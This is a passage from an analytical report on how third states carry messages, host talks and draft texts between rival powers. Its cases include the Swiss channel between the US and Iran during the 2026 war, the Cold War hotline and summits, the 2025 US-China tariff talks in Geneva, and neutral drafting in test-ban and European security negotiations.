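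Iran then fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, and sent word through the Swiss embassy that its retaliation would end there. The embassy forwarded the message within two minutes, and President Trump had it within five, according to New York Times reporting cited in Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. The missiles killed no Americans, and Trump responded with sanctions instead of force. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials in both countries found the private messages much calmer than the public threats.

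These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials and do not prove that the messages prevented a war. Trump might have held back anyway once it was clear that no Americans had died. But the Iranian message gave him a reason to wait, and a second wave of missiles would have disproved it within hours. Message carrying works well for short, urgent statements like this one that events soon confirm or refute.

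### Who carried messages in the 2026 war

In January 2026, as Iran was violently suppressing protests, the FDFA (the Swiss foreign ministry) said the channel between the United States and Iran was open and in use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026) records that the ambassador and the last five Swiss staff left Iran by land on 11 March, and the embassy closed. The ministry said it would keep the channel open but did not say how messages would reach Iranian officials. Four staff returned in late April, after the ceasefire of 8 April.

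The ministry never comments on what passes through the channel. Daniel Moeckli, head of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, says in Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* that outsiders cannot tell how much the two sides used it during the war, and that it has become one channel among many. In April the ministry described the channel as "open and available" but did not say, as it had in January, that it was in use. The change in wording is weak evidence of a decline in use, but there is much stronger evidence that other go-betweens handled the negotiations that ended the fighting.

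*Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026), an Associated Press report, reconstructs the U.S.-Iran negotiations from interviews with officials and a diplomat. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds a secret contact through Nechirvan Barzani, president of the Kurdistan region of Iraq.

| Go-between | What it did in 2026 | What made it useful |
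|---|---|---|
| Oman | Mediated indirect talks in Geneva in February | Had mediated between the two before |
| Switzerland | Kept its channel open; hosted talks in February and June | Mandate since 1980; secure venues |
| Pakistan | Led the mediation and relayed messages | Good relations with both; its army chief had a direct line to Trump |
| Qatar | Joined Pakistan in mid-May and sent officials to Tehran | Recent experience of negotiating the Gaza ceasefire |
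| Egypt | Opened a line to the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Had worked with Qatar on the Gaza ceasefire |
| Nechirvan Barzani | Asked the Guard's commander whether he backed Iran's negotiators | Personal ties in both capitals |

Pakistan did much more than carry messages. According to diplomatic sources quoted by the German broadcaster DW, its officials looked for areas of compromise and coordinated draft proposals. In June its interior minister travelled to Tehran with a message urging Iran's new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, to accept the deal. Pakistan also had goodwill in Washington, which CFR's *How Pakistan Became the Iran War's Unlikely Peace Negotiator* attributes partly to the collapse of US relations with India and partly to Pakistan's shipments of rare earths. Trump later said that he had agreed to the ceasefire as a favour to Pakistan, something Switzerland was in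 little position to ask for.

The timing was also bad for Switzerland, whose embassy in Tehran was shut when the two sides agreed the ceasefire. Distrust may have played a part too. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Swissinfo that when Switzerland joined the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Iranian officials may have feared for any money they placed in Swiss banks. But distrust cannot be the main explanation. Swissinfo reported that Iran's ambassador in Geneva still called the Swiss role constructive in March. In June the two governments and their mediators proposed holding the next stage of the talks at the Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort. Both governments were apparently content for Switzerland to host the talks but wanted a more influential broker.

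The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, but it soon collapsed. Pakistan and Qatar remained the main couriers. Iran's foreign minister said in late November that both were still passing ideas between the two sides, according to APA's *Iran's FM*. Two days later, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber quoted Iran's ambassador to Pakistan as saying the exchange had slowed. In August, Switzerland's foreign ministry told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that it too was in contact with both governments about possible talks.

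The mandate has become controversial in Switzerland. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, wants the government to give it up. She argues that it has made Switzerland too gentle with the Iranian regime and kept it from adopting some European Union sanctions. Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter, a Centre Party member of parliament, replies that a war is exactly when Switzerland should use its special position.

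### Cuba, and the limits of a mandate

Switzerland also represented the United States in Cuba from 1961, when Washington and Havana broke off relations, until they restored them in 2015. For most of that time it had fewer messages to carry than in Iran, because from 1977 American diplomats in Havana could talk to Cuban officials themselves. That year the United States and Cuba each opened an "interests section" in the other's capital, an office that formally belonged to a third state's embassy but employed the country's own diplomats. The American section worked under the Swiss flag, and Switzerland's role was mainly to give it legal cover.

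A protecting power maintains minimal contact between two governments, but this does not entitle it to a place in the talks that restore relations. When the United States and Cuba decided to restore theirs, they negotiated secretly in Canada and at the Vatican, without Switzerland. Switzerland had also represented Iran and Saudi Arabia in each other's countries for years, but it had no part in their 2023 reconciliation, which China brokered with Oman and Iraq also involved.

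### The Washington-Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union kept embassies in each other's capitals throughout the Cold War, so they did not need a protecting power, but messages between them travelled slowly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed an agreement to set up a direct link.

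The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone people often imagine. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, which gave leaders time to think before they answered. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Norwegian-made machines encrypted the text with tapes of random characters, and each government delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital.

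Denmark, Sweden and Finland therefore carried messages they could not read, so they could not distort or leak them. But a bulldozer driver near Copenhagen once cut the cable by accident, and a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. The leaders first used the link in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links, which reduced their dependence on the Nordic route.

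Rivals that can speak directly usually prefer to, because every intermediary adds a chance of delay or misunderstanding. The United States and Iran have no hotline, as *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) points out, so they relied on a Swiss fax machine in 2020. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so an incident channel between them would be closer to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. A third state might at most supply part of the route or a backup line.

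### How messages go wrong

Delays often surface as disputes over when a message was sent or received. In April 2024 Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel. Swissinfo reported that Iranian officials claimed to have given the United States 72 hours' notice, while American officials said word reached them through Switzerland only after the attack had begun. The Swiss ministry refused to comment. Outsiders cannot tell whether Iran sent the message late, it was held up on the way, or one government is misdescribing what happened. If the courier records when it receives and delivers each message, and shows both governments the record, they can at least find out where the delay occurred. However, a courier cannot hurry a government that is still undecided. In May 2026 the White House thought a deal was close, then waited more than ten days for Iran's reply.

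Distortion is harder to spot because each side sees only its own half of the exchange. A go-between that wants an agreement has a reason to make the news sound better than it is. Axios reported that by August 2026 some regional sources believed Pakistani officials were giving overly optimistic accounts of the talks to create momentum. The warning sign is repeated reports of progress that the other government's actions do not match. Written messages in the sender's own words offer some protection if the go-between puts its commentary in a separate document.

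Leaks usually appear in the press, and the courier is often not the source. The Wall Street Journal reported on the 2020 fax a week later, citing American officials. In 2026 Pakistan warned the staff who handled its secure message system that leaking could bring a life sentence, but three Pakistani officials described the talks to the Associated Press within ten days of the signing. Leaks after a deal do limited harm, but one during negotiations can force a leader to disown an offer. A government using any go-between should assume that its message may become public.

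A second channel can also carry messages that contradict the first. In May 2026 American officials suspected that Iran's negotiators did not speak for the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that had gained the most power during the war. The mediators could not reach its commander, Ahmad Vahidi, so the US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, asked Barzani to try. On 14 May a Guard official brought an encrypted phone to Barzani's office in Erbil. Vahidi used it to tell Barzani that he fully supported the negotiators, and Barzani called Gabbard with the answer. If Vahidi had instead made different demands, the Americans would have had to decide which Iranians to believe, and the negotiators would have lost much of their authority.

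Public statements can have the same effect. On 11 June, after Qatari mediators had spent the night negotiating in Tehran, Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT". The United States and Iran were already exchanging strikes, and the mediators' plane was stuck on the runway. Later that month the Iranian delegation briefly paused the talks in Switzerland over what it considered an insulting message from Trump. A go-between cannot prevent such contradictions, but it can ask each government at the outset whose statement takes precedence when two conflict.

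## Hosting talks between rival powers

Two governments that can exchange messages may still need somewhere to meet. A government that travels to its rival's capital can look like the side asking for a deal, so rivals often prefer to meet in a third country. The host starts work well before the delegations arrive.

### Preparing a meeting

A host first asks each government, separately and in private, whether it wants to meet, whom it would send and what it would discuss. Either side can then refuse without the embarrassment of doing so in public.

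The rank of the negotiators can be the hardest point to settle. During the tariff war of April 2025, the Chinese commerce minister quietly contacted the American commerce secretary, but the approach failed because the Americans wanted someone more senior. President Trump wanted to speak to Xi Jinping directly, while Chinese officials insisted on settling the details before the leaders talked. China eventually put forward Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had direct access to Xi and could meet the Americans without exposing Xi to a public scolding. These details come from Reuters reporting in Global News' *Here's how China agreed to come to the table on Trump's tariffs* (2025).

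Asking for a meeting can look weak, and in spring 2025 American and Chinese officials each insisted that the other side had asked. If the host invites both, each can say that it is only accepting an invitation. Chinese officials described Vice Premier He Lifeng's trip as a response to a Swiss invitation, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both delegations "happened to be in Switzerland", according to Quartz. The two governments can also ask the host together. Swissinfo's *How Geneva returned to the world stage* (2025) reports that, according to the Swiss foreign ministry, the United States and Ukraine did this before they met in Geneva in November 2025. A joint request protects the host from accusations of meddling, but it is possible only if the two governments can already agree to meet.

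Choosing a site for talks means choosing both a city and a building. Each government wants a city where it has a secure mission and its rival has no special advantage. Geneva suits many governments because they already keep missions to the United Nations there. The choice of building is mainly between space and privacy. A conference centre or hotel can hold large delegations but is hard to close to outsiders. In May 2025 Switzerland offered its UN ambassador's residence, an 18th-century villa in the suburb of Cologny. Journalists had guessed that the talks would be at the World Trade Organization or the Intercontinental Hotel (Dupraz-Dobias, 2025), and the residence kept the delegations away from the press.

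Delegates also need to enter the country quickly and to be safe from arrest, searches and lawsuits while they are there. Switzerland's Host State Act (English translation reprinted in United Nations, 2008) allows the government to protect international conferences and "special missions", temporary delegations that one state sends to another for a particular task. The protection can cover people, documents, diplomatic bags and communications, and can exempt delegates from entry requirements. Under the ordinance that implements the Act (text on droit-bilingue.ch), the government or the foreign ministry can grant all this by its own decision, without negotiating an agreement, which helps when ministers decide to meet at a few days' notice.

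Granting immunity can hurt the host politically, because it may have to admit someone whom others want to arrest. In August 2025 the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, could attend peace talks in Switzerland despite an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court.

### Security and its cost

Security is the most visible part of the host's work and, for a presidential summit, the most expensive. The best-documented case is the meeting between Presidents Biden and Putin on 16 June 2021 at the Villa La Grange, in a lakeside park in Geneva. According to The Local's *REVEALED* (2021), Swiss forces surrounded the park with two kilometres of fencing topped with barbed wire, closed the city-centre part of the lake and restricted airspace up to 50 kilometres away.

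Advance reports gave a figure of about 4,000 police, troops and other security staff, but the canton of Geneva later counted 1,908 police and support staff on the day, about half of them from other cantons. The army contributed 758 soldiers. The official figures and the costs below come from the Geneva Council of State's *Réponse du Conseil d'Etat à la question écrite urgente* (2021), the cantonal government's reply to a question in the local parliament.

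| Item, 2021 summit | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Security, without the army and civil protection | 5,167,000 |
| Protocol, without staff | 222,658 |
| Compensation claimed by 57 businesses | 518,600 |

These items add up to about 5.9 million francs, excluding spending by the army and the city, and some of the figures were still estimates. The federal government agreed to share the security costs only in November 2022, seventeen months after the summit, when it decided that the event had been "extraordinary". Geneva then recovered 80% of those costs, just over four million francs, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Bern to cover cost of Geneva summit*. A government planning to host should settle how costs will be divided beforehand, since the host city may not have wanted the summit.

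A meeting of ministers needs far less protection than a meeting of presidents, and few hosts publish what a ministerial meeting costs. Keeping a city permanently ready to host talks costs more. In June 2025 the Swiss government approved 269.1 million francs to keep Geneva attractive to international organisations as other cities competed for them, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Federal Council is strengthening International Geneva's position* (2025). That is about fifty times the security bill for the 2021 summit. The money supports the organisations rather than talks between rivals, but they are the reason so many governments have diplomats and secure offices in Geneva.

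### During and after the talks

Negotiators have to consult their capitals, sometimes several times a day. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke to Trump on the evening between their two days of talks in Geneva. Great powers bring their own encryption equipment and make their most sensitive calls from their own missions. The host is expected to supply reliable lines and power, and not to eavesdrop. Because it cannot prove that it isn't eavesdropping, delegations have another reason to prefer cities where they have a mission.

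The delegations and the host also have to agree on what to tell the press. A news blackout lets negotiators try out an offer without having to defend it at home. It also leaves journalists with only rumours to report, and lets each government give its own version afterwards. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reported that when the United States and the Soviet Union opened their nuclear arms talks in Helsinki in 1969, they agreed to ban all announcements and briefings, which dismayed 220 foreign correspondents. The Finnish hosts had built a press centre with 40 teletype machines, 40 telephones and 12 operators. A visitor writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation described 300 bored journalists there, waiting for a press release that would never come. The talks did not need the centre, but it gave the journalists somewhere to wait other than outside the delegations' doors.

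Protocol takes up a lot of a host's attention because guests may see a slight in any detail. World Radio Switzerland reported that in 2021 the Swiss president greeted Putin and Biden separately, and that Putin arrived twelve minutes before Biden. This order meant Putin could not keep Biden waiting, as he had done to Trump in Helsinki in 2018 by arriving more than an hour late.

Meals and walks let negotiators talk without a note-taker or colleagues listening. A host can encourage this by choosing a building with a garden and leaving gaps in the timetable. But two people who get on well may agree to something that neither government wants, as two negotiators did near Geneva in 1982.

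A host can offer to hold the next meeting, but the guests decide. It can also use the occasion for its own business. The day before the 2021 summit, Swiss ministers met Biden and discussed a possible trade agreement, scientific cooperation and a way of paying for humanitarian supplies to Iran despite American sanctions, according to the Swiss government's *Innovation, education, the economy and good offices* (2021). The host has to weigh such gains against the risk of being associated with a failure it could not prevent, a worry that World Politics Review raised about Finland before the 2018 Trump-Putin summit.

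### Helsinki and Vienna, 1969 to 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with long-range nuclear missiles and defences against them. The two governments spent months arguing about where to hold the talks.

In June 1969 the US Secretary of State, William Rogers, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Geneva was perhaps not ideal because of other activities there, and mentioned Vienna and Helsinki instead. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted a place that would reduce the "circus" around the talks. He ranked Washington and Moscow first, followed by Vienna, Geneva and Helsinki. The Soviets chose Helsinki, which was close to Leningrad. Smith complained that the city was unfit for winter negotiations and full of Soviet agents, and later described the choice as losing the "first trick in the SALT game". The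 US State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints this account from Smith's memoirs.

President Nixon objected as well. In October 1969 Dobrynin replied that the place made little difference to Moscow and suggested starting in Helsinki and moving to Vienna, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But in December, with the first round nearly over, the Soviet delegation was again insisting on Helsinki. The department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation* shows that Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, telephoned Dobrynin to remind him of the October conversation. The second round opened in Vienna in April 1970, and the talks alternated between the two cities until they ended in 1972.

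Alternating between cities meant moving two delegations and their files every few months, but neither government had to work permanently in the city it liked less, and neither could claim to have won the argument over location. A third state that wants to host a long negotiation should therefore consider offering to share the hosting. Finland was relaxed about the matter from the start. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* shows that the Finnish foreign minister told the Americans his country would be pleased to host if both powers wanted it to.

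The Finns and Austrians hosted the talks on neutral ground for two and a half years, and were discreet and patient with changing dates. They did not contribute to the terms, and some of the hardest bargaining took place in Washington, where a private channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin produced the May 1971 compromise that broke a deadlock between the delegations. Officials in the host cities did the slow technical drafting, which two busy people could not handle through a private channel. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

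Finland continued to host such talks for decades. In September 2021, the top American and Russian generals met at a Finnish government manor. Finland provided the venue but had no representative in the room, Finland Today reported. Finland joined NATO in 2023.

### The walk in the woods

In November 1981 American and Soviet negotiators began talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles, which could strike targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was deploying a new one, the SS-20. NATO planned to station American missiles in western Europe from late 1983 unless the talks made them unnecessary. The official positions were far apart, and by summer 1982 the talks had stalled.

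On 16 July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and the Soviet one, Yuli Kvitsinsky, drove into the Jura mountains near Geneva and went for a walk. Nitze had prepared a compromise on paper, and the two worked through it sitting on a log until rain drove them back to the car. Its main terms were:

- each side could have 75 missile launchers in Europe;
- the American launchers would carry four slow cruise missiles each, for 300 warheads, and the Soviet ones a single SS-20 with three warheads, for 225;
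- the United States would give up its planned Pershing II, a much faster ballistic missile;
- the Soviet Union would keep no more than 90 SS-20s in its Asian territory.

Neither negotiator had permission to offer this. They agreed to take it home as a joint exploratory package, so that neither government would appear to have made a concession. Officials in Washington objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviets kept fast missiles of their own. Moscow rejected the package too, and Kvitsinsky brought the refusal back to Geneva in September. The talks continued for another year, until the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, the day after the West German parliament voted to accept the American missiles.

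Switzerland provided the setting for the compromise but had no part in its terms. The two envoys could leave Geneva for an afternoon without attracting attention and talk in a quiet forest a short drive from the negotiating table. That was enough for them to find terms both thought reasonable, but the decision lay with their governments, and the compromise failed. A host can make it easier for negotiators to explore terms privately, but it cannot give them authority they lack. Geneva remained usable as a venue, and arms talks resumed there in March 1985. In 1987 the two powers signed a treaty in Washington that abolished their intermediate-range missiles.

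### The Geneva summits of 1985 and 2021

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for the first time in Geneva on 19 November 1985. The two governments took turns hosting on neutral ground. The Americans hosted the first day at Fleur d'Eau, a lakeside villa outside the city, and the Soviets hosted the second at their mission. On the first afternoon, Reagan suggested getting some fresh air, and the two leaders walked to a small pool house by the lake, where they talked by a fire with only their interpreters present.

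At their 1985 summit in Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev made no progress on their main dispute, Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. But they agreed to visit each other's countries and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Swiss president received each leader, and Swiss forces guarded several sites at once. Geneva also had an advantage over a remote resort because American and Soviet arms negotiators were already working there and could take up whatever the leaders agreed.

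In 2021 Switzerland prepared the summit between Biden and Putin closely with both delegations and held it at a single villa. The two presidents agreed to send their ambassadors back to each other's capitals and to begin talks on nuclear risks. American and Russian officials held the first of those talks in Geneva that July, but the United States broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight months after the summit. The 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending, had opened a period of arms reduction. Nothing Switzerland did as host explains why the two summits had different results.

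### The US-China trade talks in Geneva

By April 2025 the United States had raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had responded with tariffs of 125% on American goods. At those rates much of the trade between them was no longer worthwhile. China had also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons.

Switzerland approached both governments that month. Cassis made an unscheduled stop in China, while President Karin Keller-Sutter and Economics Minister Guy Parmelin went to Washington, where they also sought relief from American tariffs on Swiss goods. The ministry confirmed that it had tried to persuade both sides to talk in Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *China–US tariff talks place Swiss diplomacy on centre stage* (2025). Michigan Public's *U.S. and China begin talks amid tensions over Trump's tariff war* (2025) reports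 that Bessent was already due in Geneva for talks with the Swiss. The Chinese could therefore meet the Americans there without either side travelling to the other's country.

The Swiss offer was one of several reasons for the meeting. Chinese officials told Reuters that their exporters were struggling to avoid bankruptcy and that Beijing feared isolation as its trading partners began negotiating with Washington. American and Chinese officials had also been in direct contact, including at financial meetings in Washington in late April.

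On 9 May, Keller-Sutter and Parmelin met the Chinese delegation and then the American one. According to *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce* (2025), an opinion piece in *The Diplomat*, they settled the agenda and logistics in these meetings. But Blackburn (2025) reports in *Switzerland's president hopes 'Holy Spirit' will guide US-China tariff talks in Geneva* that Keller-Sutter called the meeting with the Chinese envoy merely a courtesy. Both accounts agree with the official Swiss position that Swiss officials neither sat in on the talks nor drafted any text. The Swiss role was therefore hosting rather than the "quiet mediation" *The Diplomat* describes.

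After two days of talks, the United States and China reached a deal, which they published on 12 May. The United States cut its tariff from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. The American rate had consisted of a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl and a 125% tariff that Trump had imposed in stages during April. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), the United States agreed to cancel the later stages, which left 34%, and to suspend 24 points of that for 90 days. The remaining 10% plus the unchanged fentanyl tariff made 30%. China did the same with its retaliatory tariffs and also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken since 2 April.

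### Chips and rare earths

The two sides disagreed about that last promise almost immediately. The Americans thought it covered China's April controls on seven rare earths. The Chinese replied that those controls concerned materials with military uses and were compatible with the agreement. *London Calling*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the dispute to these different readings of what each side had pledged.

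The Americans opened a second dispute over chips one day after the announcement, when the US Commerce Department issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. The department later softened the wording and removed a reference to use "anywhere in the world", Fortune (2025) reported, but Beijing accused Washington of undermining the Geneva consensus. The United States then restricted sales of chip design software and jet engines and announced that it would revoke some Chinese students' visas. Within three weeks of the deal, Trump said that China had "totally violated" it.

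Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June and sent their negotiators to London. There the two sides agreed that China would speed up its export licences for rare earths and the United States would withdraw its newest restrictions. The older American controls on advanced chips stayed in place. The tariff cuts also remained in force, but the two sides had needed a second negotiation within a month to maintain the truce in the technology dispute.

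A host that stays out of the room cannot notice when the two sides understand a phrase differently. Someone checking the draft for such differences might have asked whether "non-tariff countermeasures" included rare earths. The answer might have prevented a deal, since negotiators sometimes leave a phrase vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer.

| Place and date | Main issue | Result |
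|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 10–11 May 2025 | Tariffs above 100% | Deep cuts on both sides for 90 days |
| London, 9–10 June 2025 | Rare earths and US export controls | Faster Chinese licences; US withdrew its newest restrictions |
| Stockholm, 28–29 July 2025 | Expiry of the truce | 90 more days from 12 August |
| Madrid, 14–15 September 2025 | Chinese ownership of the video app TikTok | Framework for moving its US business to American-controlled ownership |
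| Kuala Lumpur, 25–26 October 2025 | New Chinese rare earth controls; Trump's threat of a further 100% tariff | Framework for a one-year truce, which Trump and Xi settled in South Korea on 30 October |
| Paris, March 2026 | Trade tensions before a presidential summit | Preparation for the summit |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Managing trade and investment | Plans for a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment |

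The Geneva statement allowed later talks to alternate between China and the United States, or to take place in a third country if both agreed. In 2025 the negotiators met in a series of third countries. Before they met in Paris in March 2026, a new American trade investigation into China and 15 other trading partners had raised tensions again, Fortune (2026) reported. Two months later Trump went to Beijing. As the two governments became used to meeting, they had less need for a third country to host them.

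### Whether the venue mattered

Participants praised the venue. Bessent thanked the Swiss for a place that had led to "a great deal of productivity", according to the White House's *U.S. Announces China Trade Deal in Geneva* (2025), and He Lifeng thanked them for their support and hospitality. *The Diplomat* quotes Greer as saying that the hardest discussions took place outdoors, overlooking the lake. But guests nearly always thank their host, so this praise is weak evidence that the venue helped. In the White House announcement, Greer attributed the quick agreement to officials' extensive groundwork and to differences that were perhaps smaller than people had thought.

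The later rounds are a better test of whether neutrality mattered, and it was evidently not a condition for progress on tariffs, TikTok or rare earths. Before the Geneva meeting, Lanxin Xiang, a historian of international relations, told Swissinfo that no other country could perform Switzerland's function, but within six months Britain, Sweden, Spain and Malaysia had all done so. Britain, Sweden and Spain belong to NATO, as does France, and Britain is among the closest American allies. China sent its vice premier to all of these countries, and most of the rounds produced at least as much as Geneva had.

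This comparison somewhat understates Geneva's role, because the first meeting was the hardest to arrange. Neither government wanted to seem to give in, whereas by the London talks they had a channel, named representatives and a truce to protect. Zhiwu Chen, a finance professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Swissinfo that the two sides chose a neutral third country so that neither would look weak at home. The Swiss invitation let each government explain the meeting without saying it had asked the other for one. Sweden or Malaysia could probably have done the same in May, but Switzerland had already made the offer in both capitals and Bessent was going there anyway.

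Switzerland's most plausible contribution was to make the meeting happen sooner. Both governments had strong economic reasons to talk and were already in contact, so they would probably have met somewhere before long. With tariffs at those levels, meeting even a few weeks earlier would have been valuable, but nobody can say how much time the Swiss saved, if any.

The harm from a poorly chosen venue can exceed the benefit of a well-chosen one. Russia has regarded Switzerland as biased since the Swiss adopted the European Union's sanctions in 2022, and it did not attend the talks on Ukraine in Geneva in November 2025. Two days after those talks ended, an American official was meeting a Russian delegation in Abu Dhabi.

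## Proposing texts and chairing negotiations

After their talks in Geneva in May 2025, the United States and China disagreed about what one phrase in their deal covered. A third state that drafts the agreement can catch such ambiguities, but either side can then blame that state for the terms.

### Why a third state's text can succeed

Governments have good reason to distrust a rival's proposal, because the rival is unlikely to offer terms that hurt it. Ordinary people react in the same way. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The plan seemed even-handed or good for the United States to 90% of those told it came from President Reagan, 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail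 Gorbachev.

A government also hesitates to propose a compromise itself. If it offers to split the difference, it reveals that it would settle for half, and its rival can start the next round from there. When a third state proposes the split, neither side has conceded anything until both accept.

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, turned this idea into a method called the single negotiating text. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, traces its use by President Carter at Camp David in 1978, where Egypt and Israel went through 23 drafts in 13 days. It works as follows:

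1. The two sides let one person or small team do all the drafting.
2. The drafter asks each side what it needs and why, without asking it to give anything up.
3. The drafter writes a rough text and invites both sides to criticise it. Neither has to accept or defend it.
4. The drafter rewrites the text to meet the criticisms and shows it to them again, repeating this until there is nothing left to improve.
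5. Each side says yes or no to the whole text.

In ordinary shuttle diplomacy, a go-between repeatedly asks each side for concessions before that side knows what it will get in return. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* explains that with a single text, both sides commit only once, at the end, when they can see the whole bargain. But the method does not give either side a reason to agree. Carter could offer Egypt and Israel large amounts of American aid, which a small state cannot match.

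### The 1962 memorandum on a nuclear test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating in Geneva since 1958 over a ban on nuclear tests, but could not agree on how to police it. According to the U.S. State Department, the American and British governments repeated in April 1962 that any treaty required international inspection inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government replied that NATO would use the inspectors as spies. It also argued that inspectors were unnecessary, because the Americans had just detected a Soviet underground test with their own instruments.

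A new disarmament committee had opened in Geneva that March, with American and Soviet co-chairmen. Eight of its members belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). On 16 April they submitted a joint memorandum of six short paragraphs, reprinted in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen* (1962). They proposed three things:

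- **Stations.** Existing national observation posts would watch for explosions, with better instruments and, if necessary, new posts that the parties agreed on.
- **An expert commission.** A small group of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process all the data and report on any suspicious event.
- **Inspection by invitation.** Each party would have to give the commission the facts it needed to identify an event, and "could invite" it to visit the site. If the commission still could not decide, it would consult the government concerned about further steps, including a visit, and that government would give "speedy and full co-operation".

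The last point left the main dispute open. The Soviet government concluded that each state would decide for itself whether to admit inspectors, and three days later it offered to negotiate on that basis. The Americans and British put more weight on the duty to cooperate and accepted the memorandum only as "one of the bases" for negotiation. The two sides also disagreed about the stations. A Soviet delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that national posts would replace the international network the West wanted, although the eight had allowed for new posts as well.

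The American delegation found this ambiguity useful. It explained in a confidential message in May (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*) that it had hedged all its statements about the memorandum while appearing to explore it seriously. It had also turned the debate into a quarrel over whose reading was correct, which deterred the eight from explaining what they meant. The delegation mainly feared that the Soviet Union would write a full draft treaty based on the memorandum, which would force the Americans to take a position.

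The eight had told the committee that they were offering new ideas, not a complete treaty. If they had stated plainly whether a government could refuse an inspection, they would probably have lost the support of one side. They left both readings open, which let each power accept the memorandum without changing its policy. Under Fisher's method, the drafter would have treated the two readings as criticism of the text and tried another version.

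The powers eventually reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban. From a distance, instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States still wanted on-site inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union offered two or three a year and the Americans asked for seven. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they trusted their own instruments to detect a violation. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The Soviet government had suggested a similar division in November 1961, but with a promise not to test underground until the parties had agreed on controls. The 1963 treaty contained no such promise, and both powers went on testing underground for decades.

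### Neutral drafts in the European security talks

Neutral states got more practice at drafting in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of East-West meetings that began in the early 1970s. Its 35 participants, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, adopted texts only by consensus.

In September 1973 Switzerland submitted a draft convention that would have required European states to take legal disputes to arbitration and other disputes to conciliation. Rudolf Bindschedler, the Swiss foreign ministry's legal adviser, wrote the draft. The Soviet Union and its allies, except Romania, rejected compulsory procedures on principle. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the conference's founding agreement, the participants promised only to keep studying the idea.

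The Swiss kept pressing, and in 1992 European states agreed on a weaker system, with compulsory conciliation and voluntary arbitration for those that joined. Its court opened in Geneva in 1995, and no state brought it a case in its first 25 years. The original Swiss plan would have taken decisions away from governments that had not asked for help with any particular dispute. Governments give up much less when they consider a compromise draft, because they keep control of the result.

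The neutral and non-aligned states, among them Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, had more success when they drafted as a group, though not every time. According to Ghebali (2021), in *The Diplomacy of Détente*, delegations at a meeting in Belgrade in 1977 and 1978 submitted 109 proposals and adopted none, despite the group's efforts. At the next meeting, in Madrid, the participants could not agree on an agenda by the opening day in November 1980, and stopped the clock just before midnight. Three days later, the Soviet Union accepted a timetable the group had proposed.

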